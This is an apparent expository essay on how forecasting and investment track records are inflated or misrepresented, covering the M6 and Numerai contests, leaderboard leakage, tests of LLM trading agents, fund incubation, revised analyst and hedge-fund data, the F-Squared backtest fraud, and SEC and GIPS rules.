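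Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about 11 teams (38 × 47 / 163) to beat both. Among teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all twelve rounds, but none beat the investment benchmark in all twelve.

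Many of these year-long records did not test an active forecaster, because the organisers reused a team's last entry if it sent nothing new, and 39 of the 163 teams submitted only once. They also banned private exchanges of information, which they considered equivalent to entering several teams, and disqualified teams when they had enough evidence of it.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, examined whether the best investment results required skill. The 99th-percentile score among the real teams was 26.2, which corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.7. Staněk simulated 163 teams that picked their positions at random, using market returns from the contest year, and their 99th-percentile score averaged 29.8. A test of whether all the real teams had the same expected Sharpe ratio gave a p-value of 0.926, so the differences between them were no larger than luck would produce.

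Some of the teams may still have had skill. Staněk also simulated a forecaster good enough to earn almost twice the equal-weight benchmark's expected score. This forecaster finished in the top ten only 15% of the time, so a one-year contest will usually fail to identify someone this good.

### Why extra risk helps in a ranking

Prizes for the highest ranks give entrants a reason to differ from one another, even if that makes their forecasts less accurate. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives an example with 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%. Each outcome counts as 1 or 0, the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, and the lowest total wins. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities says 50% every time and scores exactly 25.

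Another contestant forecasts 40% or 60% at random. A forecast on the correct side of 50% adds 0.16 to the total, and one on the wrong side adds 0.36, so the expected total is 26, which is worse than the perfect forecaster's. But the total varies by about one point either way, so the contestant has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If 20 people do this independently, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 95%.

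In Aldous's simulated tournament, 300 contestants had typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best never won. This advantage for less accurate contestants was weaker when even the best made sizeable errors. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, but real forecasters often read the same news and make the same mistakes.

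According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), forecasters who care about their rank in a contest usually want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

The M6 investment score divided returns by risk, so just buying riskier assets would not have worked. But about 75% of the teams' positions were bets on rising prices, so a team could stand out by betting on falls. Staněk's strategy, designed to maximize the chance of finishing first, starts with mostly bets on falling prices. If it takes the lead, it switches to bets on rises so that it gains when its rivals do. If it is far behind near the end, it bets on falls again. The table compares the strategy with other entries in simulated contests.

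| Entry | Expected score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| Equal amounts in every asset | 6.4 | 0.1% |
| Skilled forecaster | 11.8 | 1.5% |
| Strategy designed to finish first | −6.8 | 1.9% |

The strategy had a negative expected return, yet it won more often than the skilled forecaster. It also finished at the bottom unusually often. Against a random reshuffling of the real entries and returns, it came first 5.9% of the time. Staněk writes that its expected score was inferior in both tests, but in the second it was slightly higher than a typical entry's (−1.4 against −2.5), probably because markets did poorly that year. Only the first test therefore shows that a worse investor can be more likely to win.

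The real results fit this pattern. Across the four quarterly rankings and the final one, teams that bet on falling prices more than the median team took 24 of the 25 top-five places. They were also common at the bottom. This does not show why they bet this way, because a team that sincerely expected prices to fall could have made the same bets.

### Numerai's tournament

Numerai avoids this incentive by paying for scores instead of ranks. According to Numerai's *Getting Started*, participants download new data from Tuesday to Saturday, run their own models and upload a number for each stock. They can stake NMR, the company's digital token, on their predictions. After four or twelve weeks, depending on the round, Numerai pays more NMR for a good score or destroys part of the stake for a bad one. It combines the staked predictions, giving more weight to larger stakes, and its hedge fund trades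 on the result.

Until recently, participants hid their models, and Numerai hid the names of the stocks and the dates. According to Numerai's *Office Hours with Arbitrage*, a set of answers drawn from a participant's video series, the company once tried a form of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data. The encryption expanded one megabyte to 16 gigabytes, so Numerai disguised the data in simpler ways. Contestants had undone Optiver's disguise, but Numerai relies less on secrecy because its payouts depend on future returns.

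In October 2026 Numerai removed much of the disguise from its data. Its *v6.0 Dataset* lists "real stock identifiers" and gives dates for its historical files. A participant or a language model can now use knowledge of those years when building a model, so good results on the historical data deserve more suspicion than before.

Participants have some protection against the organiser. According to Numerai's *What is Atomic Blockchain Staking?*, the contract that holds their stakes also records a hash of each submission, so a participant could show that someone had altered a prediction. But Numerai posts the payout results itself. It also keeps its fund's performance private, so outsiders cannot tell from the tournament whether the combined predictions make money.

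*Office Hours* states that multiple accounts are against the rules, though they were once allowed. In a May 2020 episode of the video series, summarized on Numerai's website, the host answered a question about how best to use a "new ten accounts limit". On the company's forum, users in the thread *Are there tournament rules that can be violated* describe a later limit of 15 models per account. They disagree about whether members of a team or family may each have an account, and one calls this "the grey area".

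Numerai's original payment scheme shows how a second account could be valuable. Craib, Bradway and colleagues (2017), in *Numeraire*, proposed an auction in which participants offered to risk $c$ tokens for each dollar they might win. They won if their predictions scored better than saying 50% every time. If a dollar buys $e$ tokens, the bet is worth making only if the chance of winning is at least

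$$p=\frac{c}{c+e}.$$

With $e=1$, someone who offers four tokens per dollar needs to win 80% of the time. The aim was to discourage people with overfitted models from betting much.

Suppose instead that one person offers half a token per dollar from each of two accounts and stakes 100 tokens on each. The first account submits predictions slightly above or below 50%, and the second submits their mirror images. One of the two will almost always beat 50%. If the prize pool has not run out, that account wins $200 and the other loses $100, so the person gains $100 without any skill.

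*Office Hours* gives this kind of attack as the reason good and bad scores now have symmetric effects. Betting both for and against the same model therefore earns nothing. Payouts depend on the number of tokens staked, not the number of people, so splitting a stake among several accounts brings no advantage. The same document says that Numerai changed the rules whenever participants found a way to game the payouts, and that it can cancel earnings for abuse.

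Running extra models can still give a participant a misleading reputation, because Numerai scores predictions for free, even without a stake. If someone ran 15 worthless, independent models for a year, the best would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio between 1.7 and 1.8. Participants can sell predictions through an independent marketplace, where a buyer might see only the best model. Numerai never deletes a model's score history, but its owner can start a new one at any time.

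### How a leaderboard leaks the answers

Many contests use past data and show entrants their scores on a hidden test set. Each score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose the test set contains 250 days and entrants predict whether the market rose or fell on each. An entrant submits "up" for every day and scores 52.0%. The entrant then changes the first day to "down". If the score rises to 52.4%, the market fell that day, and if it drops to 51.6%, the market rose. After doing this for every day, the entrant knows every answer in the test set.

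Limiting submissions helps less than one might expect. In a 250-day test, an entrant could submit 100 sets of random guesses and reverse every set that scores below 50%. Each set would then be right on about 52.5% of the days, on average, and a majority vote among the 100 sets would be right on about 69%, without the entrant ever looking at a price. Over the next 250 days, the same vote would be right about half the time.

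Numerai reports that participants in its financial forecasting contest once used fast, detailed scores to "reverse-engineer features" of its data, and it no longer shows scores on its hidden test set. Craib and colleagues note that participants overfit deliberately when historical scores decide who gets paid. Organisers can also round the scores they show, or base the final ranking on a second test set whose scores they have kept hidden.

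A contest about future returns avoids the problem because its leaderboard covers only days whose prices are already public, but the leaderboard can still reveal what rivals are doing. M6 updated its leaderboard every day, and Staněk points out that after the first round teams could have deduced from it that most others were betting that prices would rise. A team playing for rank mainly needed to know this.

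### Live and replayed tests of trading agents

Large language models are often hidden models too, since outsiders can send them questions but not inspect them. Researchers can test them as traders either live, as prices arrive, or by replaying past markets. Live tests are rare, and Zhang found only six among the 75 papers with a trading test. One was DeepFund, a 2025 project in which language models manage a fund in real time, so the outcome cannot be available to them in advance.

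Live tests are also short, and they cannot be repeated on the same days for later models. LiveTradeBench, for example, ran for 50 days. If these were trading days, an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from them has a standard error of about 2.2, so even an excellent trader could easily appear to have no skill.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two systems they built and ran themselves. They call their trading record six months long, but it covers 21 days and then 69 days of trading, separated by almost three months. In a large replay study, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six models on three periods of the US stock market.

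| Test | Type | Length | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues, small cryptocurrencies | Live, real money | 21 days | None | 16% of accounts made a profit |
| Barton and colleagues, leveraged futures | Live prices, mostly simulated money | 69 days | Human retail traders, compared over the last four days | Agents won 41% of trades, humans 50% |
| Barton and colleagues, model comparison | Replay | 416 decisions from seven days | Best achievable result | No measurable difference among three models |
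| Wang | Replay | 217, 251 and 253 trading days | An S&P 500 fund, and random stocks from the same sectors | No significant stock-picking skill in 91 runs |

The comparison with human traders is weaker than its size suggests, because the agents made their 353 trades on only four days, and trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together. The losses over the longer period are better evidence. By late July, the agents in the futures test had lost $217,000, mostly in simulated money. Real losses would probably have been larger, because the simulation charged nothing for holding positions and filled every order at the quoted price.

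Barton and colleagues also found that much of the agents' behaviour came from the software around the model. The user's risk setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed. The software showed agents only the three biggest risers, and the agents bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two were otherwise similar. Starting an identical agent 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. A trading record like this is therefore weak evidence about the model alone.

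A replay can test many models and settings on the same days, but it may let them use information that was not yet available. Wang shows how easily this happens with a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after each headline appeared. Many headlines came out after the market closed, so the first backtest had the rule trading at a closing price set before the news.

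A model's training data may also cover the test period. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data, and its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. Wang therefore ran each period both with real names and with names and dates masked. To check the software for leaks of future data, Wang replaced all prices and news after a chosen day with random data and confirmed that the model's inputs up to that day stayed the same. This check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted, provided the agent made a decision on the chosen day.

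Wang divided each run's return into the part explained by exposure to the market and common investment styles, and alpha, the part left for stock picking to explain. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash, and for the same reason most of them earned less than the market in the two rising periods. When Wang replaced each stock they traded with a random one from the same sector, the agents' actual choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

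A single run could not have detected moderate skill, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year and only an alpha of around 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all 91 runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes it very unlikely that these agents had useful stock-picking skill on average. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. A firm that ran one agent several times and published only the best run could therefore appear to have a much better model.

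## Records that were selected, rewritten or misdescribed

Fund companies can select among whole funds, as a firm could select among repeated runs of one trading agent. In a practice called incubation, a company starts several funds privately, runs them for a while, and then opens some of them to the public. The returns it advertises for those funds are real and come from the years it gives, but investors don't hear about the funds it closed.

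*Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, from the Darden School of Business, describes a firm that started a dozen or so funds this way. One of them returned 30%, and investors put more than $2 billion into it after it opened, but its later performance was mediocre. Luck alone can produce such a winner. If twelve unskilled funds have annual returns that vary independently around the market's, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of them will on average beat the market by more than 16 points in its first year.

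In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and that this advantage disappeared once the public could invest. The funds also attracted more money than others when they opened. Counting their returns from before then makes new funds as a group look better than they were for public investors. Researchers can remove this bias by leaving out very young funds, or returns from before a fund received its ticker symbol, but not by leaving out small funds. A fund usually gets its symbol around the time it opens to the public.

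Selection may not explain the whole 3.5%. *Star Creation*, a legal article, reports that some companies subsidize their incubated funds and stop once outsiders can invest. In an earlier paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter*, Evans (2009) found that companies were more likely to open funds with high total returns, the figure that looks best in an advertisement, while risk-adjusted returns made no difference.

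Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds*, found a similar average advantage of up to 3.41% a year, but many of the funds that companies opened had done badly in incubation. These tended to be of a type that attracts a lot of money.

All of this is ordinary selection, not proven deception. *Star Creation* still calls incubation misleading, because companies do not reveal the selection, and argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must address it better. According to Gibson and Finke (2014), companies register incubated funds with the SEC when they create them, so a patient investor might be able to trace the failures. A public list of every fund a company had started, including those it closed, would make this easy, just as a numbered list of forecasts stops a forecaster from sealing many and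 revealing one. Without such a list, investors can ignore a fund's record from before it opened to the public.

### Indexes with a history from before they existed

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and most ETFs track an index. A provider planning a new ETF can have an index company write the rules for an index and calculate what it would have returned in earlier years. The new fund then has a long performance chart that is mostly a backtest.

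*Joined at the Hip* (2012), by three researchers at the fund company Vanguard, compared such indexes before and after launch. The indexes beat the US stock market by about 10 percentage points a year on average in the five years before launch, then lagged it by about one point a year in the five years after. Vanguard sells funds that track the whole market, so the result suited its business, but others with the same index data could repeat the calculation.

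Part of the fall probably comes from the timing of launches. In *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023), Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues found that specialized ETFs lost about 30% of their value over their first five years, after adjusting for risk. They attributed this to providers launching funds when the underlying stocks were already overvalued, which fits Liu's finding about strategies launched after strong runs.

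If the provider labels the early years as a backtest, this too is selection without deception. The launch date is then an adequate safeguard because it separates the in-sample values from those the index company publishes under rules it has already fixed.

### Analyst ratings that changed in the archive

Investors can also look up old forecasts in a database that the forecasters do not maintain. I/B/E/S, which once belonged to Thomson Financial, records brokerage analysts' ratings of US stocks. Each entry has a date and a rating on a five-point scale from strong buy to strong sell.

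*Rewriting History*, by Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, compared copies of the whole database from seven dates between 2000 and 2007. Each copy should have repeated the previous one and added newer ratings, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records for the same period differed from one copy to the next. The largest change came between the 2004 and 2005 copies, when 92,244 of 450,225 records disappeared.

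| Change | Records, all copies | Thomson's main explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 131,413 | Clerks overwrote entries in a translation table; Thomson removed ratings it had included by mistake |
| Added | 74,214 | Staff restored ratings that had disappeared; ratings from eight quantitative research groups got in by mistake |
| Analyst's name removed | 23,828 | A 2003 review changed the file that links analysts to companies |
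| Rating altered | 15,828 | Brokers with a new rating scale asked Thomson to restate their old ratings |

The translation table converted each broker's wording into the five-point scale. If a broker used "market perform" for a hold, a clerk might type "mkt. performer" over that entry instead of adding a new line. The program could then no longer convert "market perform", so it left every past rating with that wording out of the next copy. One broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" ratings in September 2001. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers.

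These changes affected backtests. Ljungqvist and colleagues compared earlier copies with the 2007 copy, in which Thomson had corrected its errors, after also undoing the restatements that brokers had requested. In this corrected copy, stocks rose by an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 2.30% in the 2004 copy. A strategy that followed changes in analysts' average ratings from January 2001 to July 2002 earned 15.6% a year more in the 2002 copy than in the corrected one, before trading costs. The 2002 copy also overstated the performance gap between analysts with good past picks and those with bad ones by 20.5%. The errors generally changed the size of the results but not their direction.

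An early draft of *Rewriting History* appeared in 2006, and Klein (2006), in a blog post of the same name, took it as evidence that someone had manipulated the ratings to make analysts look better. The later evidence does not establish this. The affected ratings were too optimistic in the first three copies and too pessimistic in the next three. A clerical error that deletes every "sell" rating from one broker can also create a strong pattern by accident. But the explanations come from Thomson itself, and in every copy the ratings furthest from the consensus were more likely than others to have changed.

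Thomson began issuing guidance about the errors in May 2007, but only to clients who asked for it and signed a nondisclosure agreement. It also corrected the process that had caused most of the deletions and planned a version of the database that would show each rating as it originally stood.

The owner of such a database can change a rating's date like any other entry, so a date of 14 March 1999 doesn't prove that the rating was issued that day. The archive that held Sornette's sealed forecasts provides better evidence because it keeps the old versions. Ljungqvist and colleagues could find the changes only because they had old copies to compare. Someone who repeated an earlier study with a fresh download might have got a different answer without knowing why.

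If Thomson had kept every version and published a hash of each, any user could have checked which ratings had changed and when. The hashes alone would have shown that a file had changed, but not what it used to contain. The old versions would also have prevented a form of look-ahead, in which a backtest trades on ratings that no investor saw at the time. This can happen when a broker restates its 1999 ratings on a scale it adopted in 2002.

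### Hedge funds that revised their returns

Hedge funds report their monthly returns to commercial databases, which investors use to compare funds. Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2015), in *Change You Can Believe In*, compared versions of these databases from 2007 to 2011 to see whether funds had changed returns they had already reported.

According to a summary by Patton (2016), 44.9% of 12,128 funds had changed at least one monthly return by 0.01 percentage points or more. The journal article gave this figure as 49%, and the next issue carried an erratum by Patton and colleagues. 21.3% of the funds had changed a return by at least one percentage point. The average monthly return was 0.62%, so a one-point revision could turn a typical month into a loss.

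Funds lowered past returns more often than they raised them, and by larger amounts. An investor who chose a fund from its first reported returns therefore saw, on average, a better record than the revised one. One anonymous fund reported a double-digit gain for a month in late 2008, which put it in the top tenth of funds. A few months later it changed this to a large loss, and by mid-2009 it had closed.

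Revisions can have innocent explanations. Corrections of typing errors account for less than 2% of them. Funds also have to estimate the value of holdings that seldom trade, and may correct those estimates within weeks. This could explain many of the 27% of revisions that affected returns from the previous three months, but almost half of all revisions affected returns more than a year old.

Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* objected that nearly every fund adjusts its figures after an audit and that the changes were trivial. The article had mistaken the study's smallest revision, 0.01%, for the average. Patton and colleagues replied that the average was 0.82% a month. The writer conceded the error but maintained that investors regard revisions as routine. The point about audits has some merit, because a calendar-year audit finished the following spring could change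 returns from about 16 months earlier.

Earning performance fees sooner may be another motive. If a fund with a high-water mark lowers an old return, it may also lower the peak it has to pass before it can charge these fees. Funds with a high-water mark lowered the returns they revised by an average of 0.62 percentage points, while those without one raised them by 0.40. This pattern fits the motive but does not prove it, because the database record does not set a fund's fees and the fund would have to change its own accounts as well.

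Funds that had never revised their returns later outperformed funds that had by about 0.3 percentage points a month, or 3.6 percentage points a year. Revisions are therefore a useful warning sign, although careless valuation by poor managers could explain the pattern as well as dishonesty could. A database could show revisions by keeping each return as first reported alongside any later figure.

### The F-Squared backtest

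F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts firm, went further and sold a backtest as the record of real accounts. The SEC's *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014) is an unusually reliable source because the firm admitted the main facts. Its product, AlphaSector, moved money among nine ETFs, each covering one US industry. A weekly signal determined whether it owned each ETF.

F-Squared created AlphaSector in September 2008 and advertised a record going back to April 2001. It said in its marketing that investors' money had followed the strategy throughout and that the returns were "not backtested". Howard Present, the chief executive, said that a private wealth adviser had told him about using such a strategy for clients. Present never saw records of this, and the SEC found that the adviser had never used such a strategy.

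The signals came from the adviser's intern, who was 14 years old in 2001. He calculated three sets from past prices and sent them to Present. The first set was positive when the average closing price over the last 61 weeks had risen since the previous week, and the second applied the same rule to 41 weeks. The third came from the intern's own algorithm. Present had an employee use the 61-week signals up to June 2006, the 41-week signals for the next two years, and the algorithm for the last three months.

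F-Squared and Present also tried several ways of turning the signals into a portfolio before settling on the advertised rules. The record therefore came from a search, and the SEC's order does not give the number of trials.

The employee then made a timing error. If $P_t$ is the closing price in week $t$ and $A_t$ is the 41-week average, the change in the average is

$$A_t-A_{t-1}=\frac{P_t-P_{t-41}}{41}.$$

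The signal is positive if this week's closing price is above the one 41 weeks earlier, so nobody can know it until the week ends. Suppose the comparison price is 100 for two successive weeks, and the ETF closes at 98 on the first Friday and 103 on the second. The signal turns positive on the second Friday, when an investor could buy at about 103. F-Squared's calculation dated the purchase a week earlier, at 98. It also dated sales before the falls that triggered them.

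The table shows how $100,000 would have grown between April 2001 and August 2008.

| Investment | Final value | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | $128,000 | 3.4% |
| AlphaSector with correct timing | $138,000 | 4.5% |
| AlphaSector as advertised | $235,000 | 12.2% |

With correct timing, the strategy beat the index by about one percentage point a year, which is very weak evidence of skill after a search through several sets of rules. The timing error made the profit 3.6 times as large, which the SEC loosely describes as an increase of about 350%.

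According to an SEC press release (2014), the analyst who made the error tried to explain it to Present in late September 2008. F-Squared advertised the inflated figures for another five years. By June 2014, investors had about $28.5 billion in AlphaSector strategies.

### Why clients could not check the record

According to the First Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Navellier & Associates, Inc* (2024), Peter Knapp, a lawyer at the advisory firm Navellier & Associates, asked Present in October 2009 for the trade confirmations, the receipts that brokers issue for each trade. Present said that a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing them. He instead sent a spreadsheet, which F-Squared could have produced without making any of the trades it listed.

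Present also supplied a letter from Nasdaq, which calculated the AlphaSector index from F-Squared's data. Nasdaq had published the index daily since 13 October 2008, but not the earlier values, which were invented. Knapp noted that F-Squared would not show him its calculations, but he recommended the product anyway, partly because he thought Nasdaq's involvement made it more legitimate.

A statistical test of the returns would not have exposed the timing error, because it would have counted the resulting profit as skill. Clients could not rebuild the record either, since F-Squared advertised an algorithm while most of the record came from simple moving averages. The company that supplied the signals had what it needed to rebuild the record, and in July 2013 its executives told Present that they could not reproduce the advertised performance.

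That replication exposed a problem, but two simpler checks would have stopped the sale much earlier. Investors could have insisted on broker confirmations or a copy of the signals dated before 2008, but neither existed. They could also have counted only the returns since October 2008, when Nasdaq began publishing the index. In October 2009, that would have been a one-year record. A holdout would not have exposed the error if F-Squared had simulated the held-out years with the same timing.

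Louis Navellier, who ran Navellier & Associates, worked out the problem in 2011. He wrote to colleagues that "Any idiot can make up numbers on a spreadsheet!" and later that the system smelled like fraud. His firm kept telling clients that the returns were not backtested. In 2013 it sold its AlphaSector business to F-Squared for $14 million without telling clients why.

### Penalties and the claim that nobody was harmed

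F-Squared settled with the SEC in December 2014 and filed for bankruptcy in 2015. The SEC also pursued advisers that had repeated its claims.

| Defendant | Result |
|---|---|
| F-Squared | $30 million of profits surrendered and a $5 million penalty |
| Howard Present | $13.8 million, after a jury found him liable |
| Virtus Investment Advisers | $16.5 million settlement |
| 13 other advisory firms | $2.2 million in penalties, from $100,000 to $500,000 each |
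| Navellier & Associates and Louis Navellier | More than $22 million of profits surrendered |

The SEC's *Court Orders Former F-Squared CEO to Pay Over $13 Million* (2018) gives the figure for Present, and its *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015) gives the one for Virtus. Brush's *SEC Rings Up F-Squared Piggybackers For $2.2M In Penalties* (2016) gives the total for the 13 firms, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. In *Investment Advisers Paying Penalties for Advertising False Performance Claims* (2016), the SEC describes those firms as negligent and says that an adviser must verify another firm's performance claims before repeating them.

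The jury found that Present had been reckless, which is less serious than knowingly lying. He called the violation "victimless" because the strategy had performed well since its launch. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Present* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that AlphaSector was not a sham and set a lower penalty partly for that reason. But it pointed out that he had sold an untested strategy to investors who particularly feared a crash, telling them it had already protected real clients in two crashes.

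Navellier also argued that its investors had not lost money. The SEC had asked the courts for disgorgement, an order to give up profits from wrongdoing, and US appeals courts disagreed on whether this required proof of investor losses. The Supreme Court declined to hear Navellier's case in June 2025, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Disgorgement Stuck in Circuit Split After Supreme Court Declines to Intervene* (2025). A year later, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, the Court ruled unanimously that the SEC does not need such proof, according to Cadigan, Shah and Skey's *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (2026). A firm that sells a false record can therefore lose its profits even if the strategy makes money.

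### What advertising rules require

The F-Squared cases applied an older advertising rule. Its replacement, the SEC's Marketing Rule, has bound registered advisers since November 2022. It treats backtests, model portfolios and projections as hypothetical performance, meaning results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. An adviser may advertise them if it:

1. has policies designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely financial situation and goals of the intended audience;
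2. gives enough information for that audience to understand the criteria and assumptions behind them;
3. explains, or in some cases offers to explain, their risks and limitations.

The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that it can prove any material factual claim if the SEC asks. This requirement addresses F-Squared's false statement that real money had followed the strategy since 2001. The rule is less effective against overfitting because it does not expressly require advisers to disclose how many strategies they tried. An adviser could comply while advertising the best of 1,000 backtests, as long as it was accurately labelled. Advertisements for mutual funds and ETFs fall under separate rules.

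The SEC brought its first case under the new rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management. Titan had advertised annual returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy, based on three weeks of hypothetical performance. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, compounded for a year, produces a return of that size. A longer test period would have exposed the claim. The following month, nine more firms agreed to pay a combined $850,000 for showing hypothetical performance to the general public on their websites without the required policies. Those nine cases concerned missing policies, so they do not show that the firms' backtests were wrong.

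### What GIPS verification covers

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, publishes the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a set of voluntary rules for firms that report performance. A firm that claims to comply must group accounts with the same strategy into a composite and report their combined return. It must keep closed accounts in the composite's history, so it cannot show only the accounts that did well. It also may not join a backtest to a record of real accounts, which F-Squared did.

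A firm can claim compliance without an outside check, or pay an independent verifier to test whether it designed its policies to meet the standards and applied those policies across the whole firm. Verification does not guarantee that any performance report is accurate. For more assurance, the firm can commission a separate examination of one composite, in which the verifier tests the accounts and calculations behind it.

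Either check could have exposed F-Squared's early record, because there were no client accounts from 2001 to 2008 to put in a composite. Navellier wrote in 2011 that he had been told the figures were GIPS-verified, and he called this a lie. He could have found this out before his firm licensed the product by asking for the verifier's report and confirming it with the verifier.
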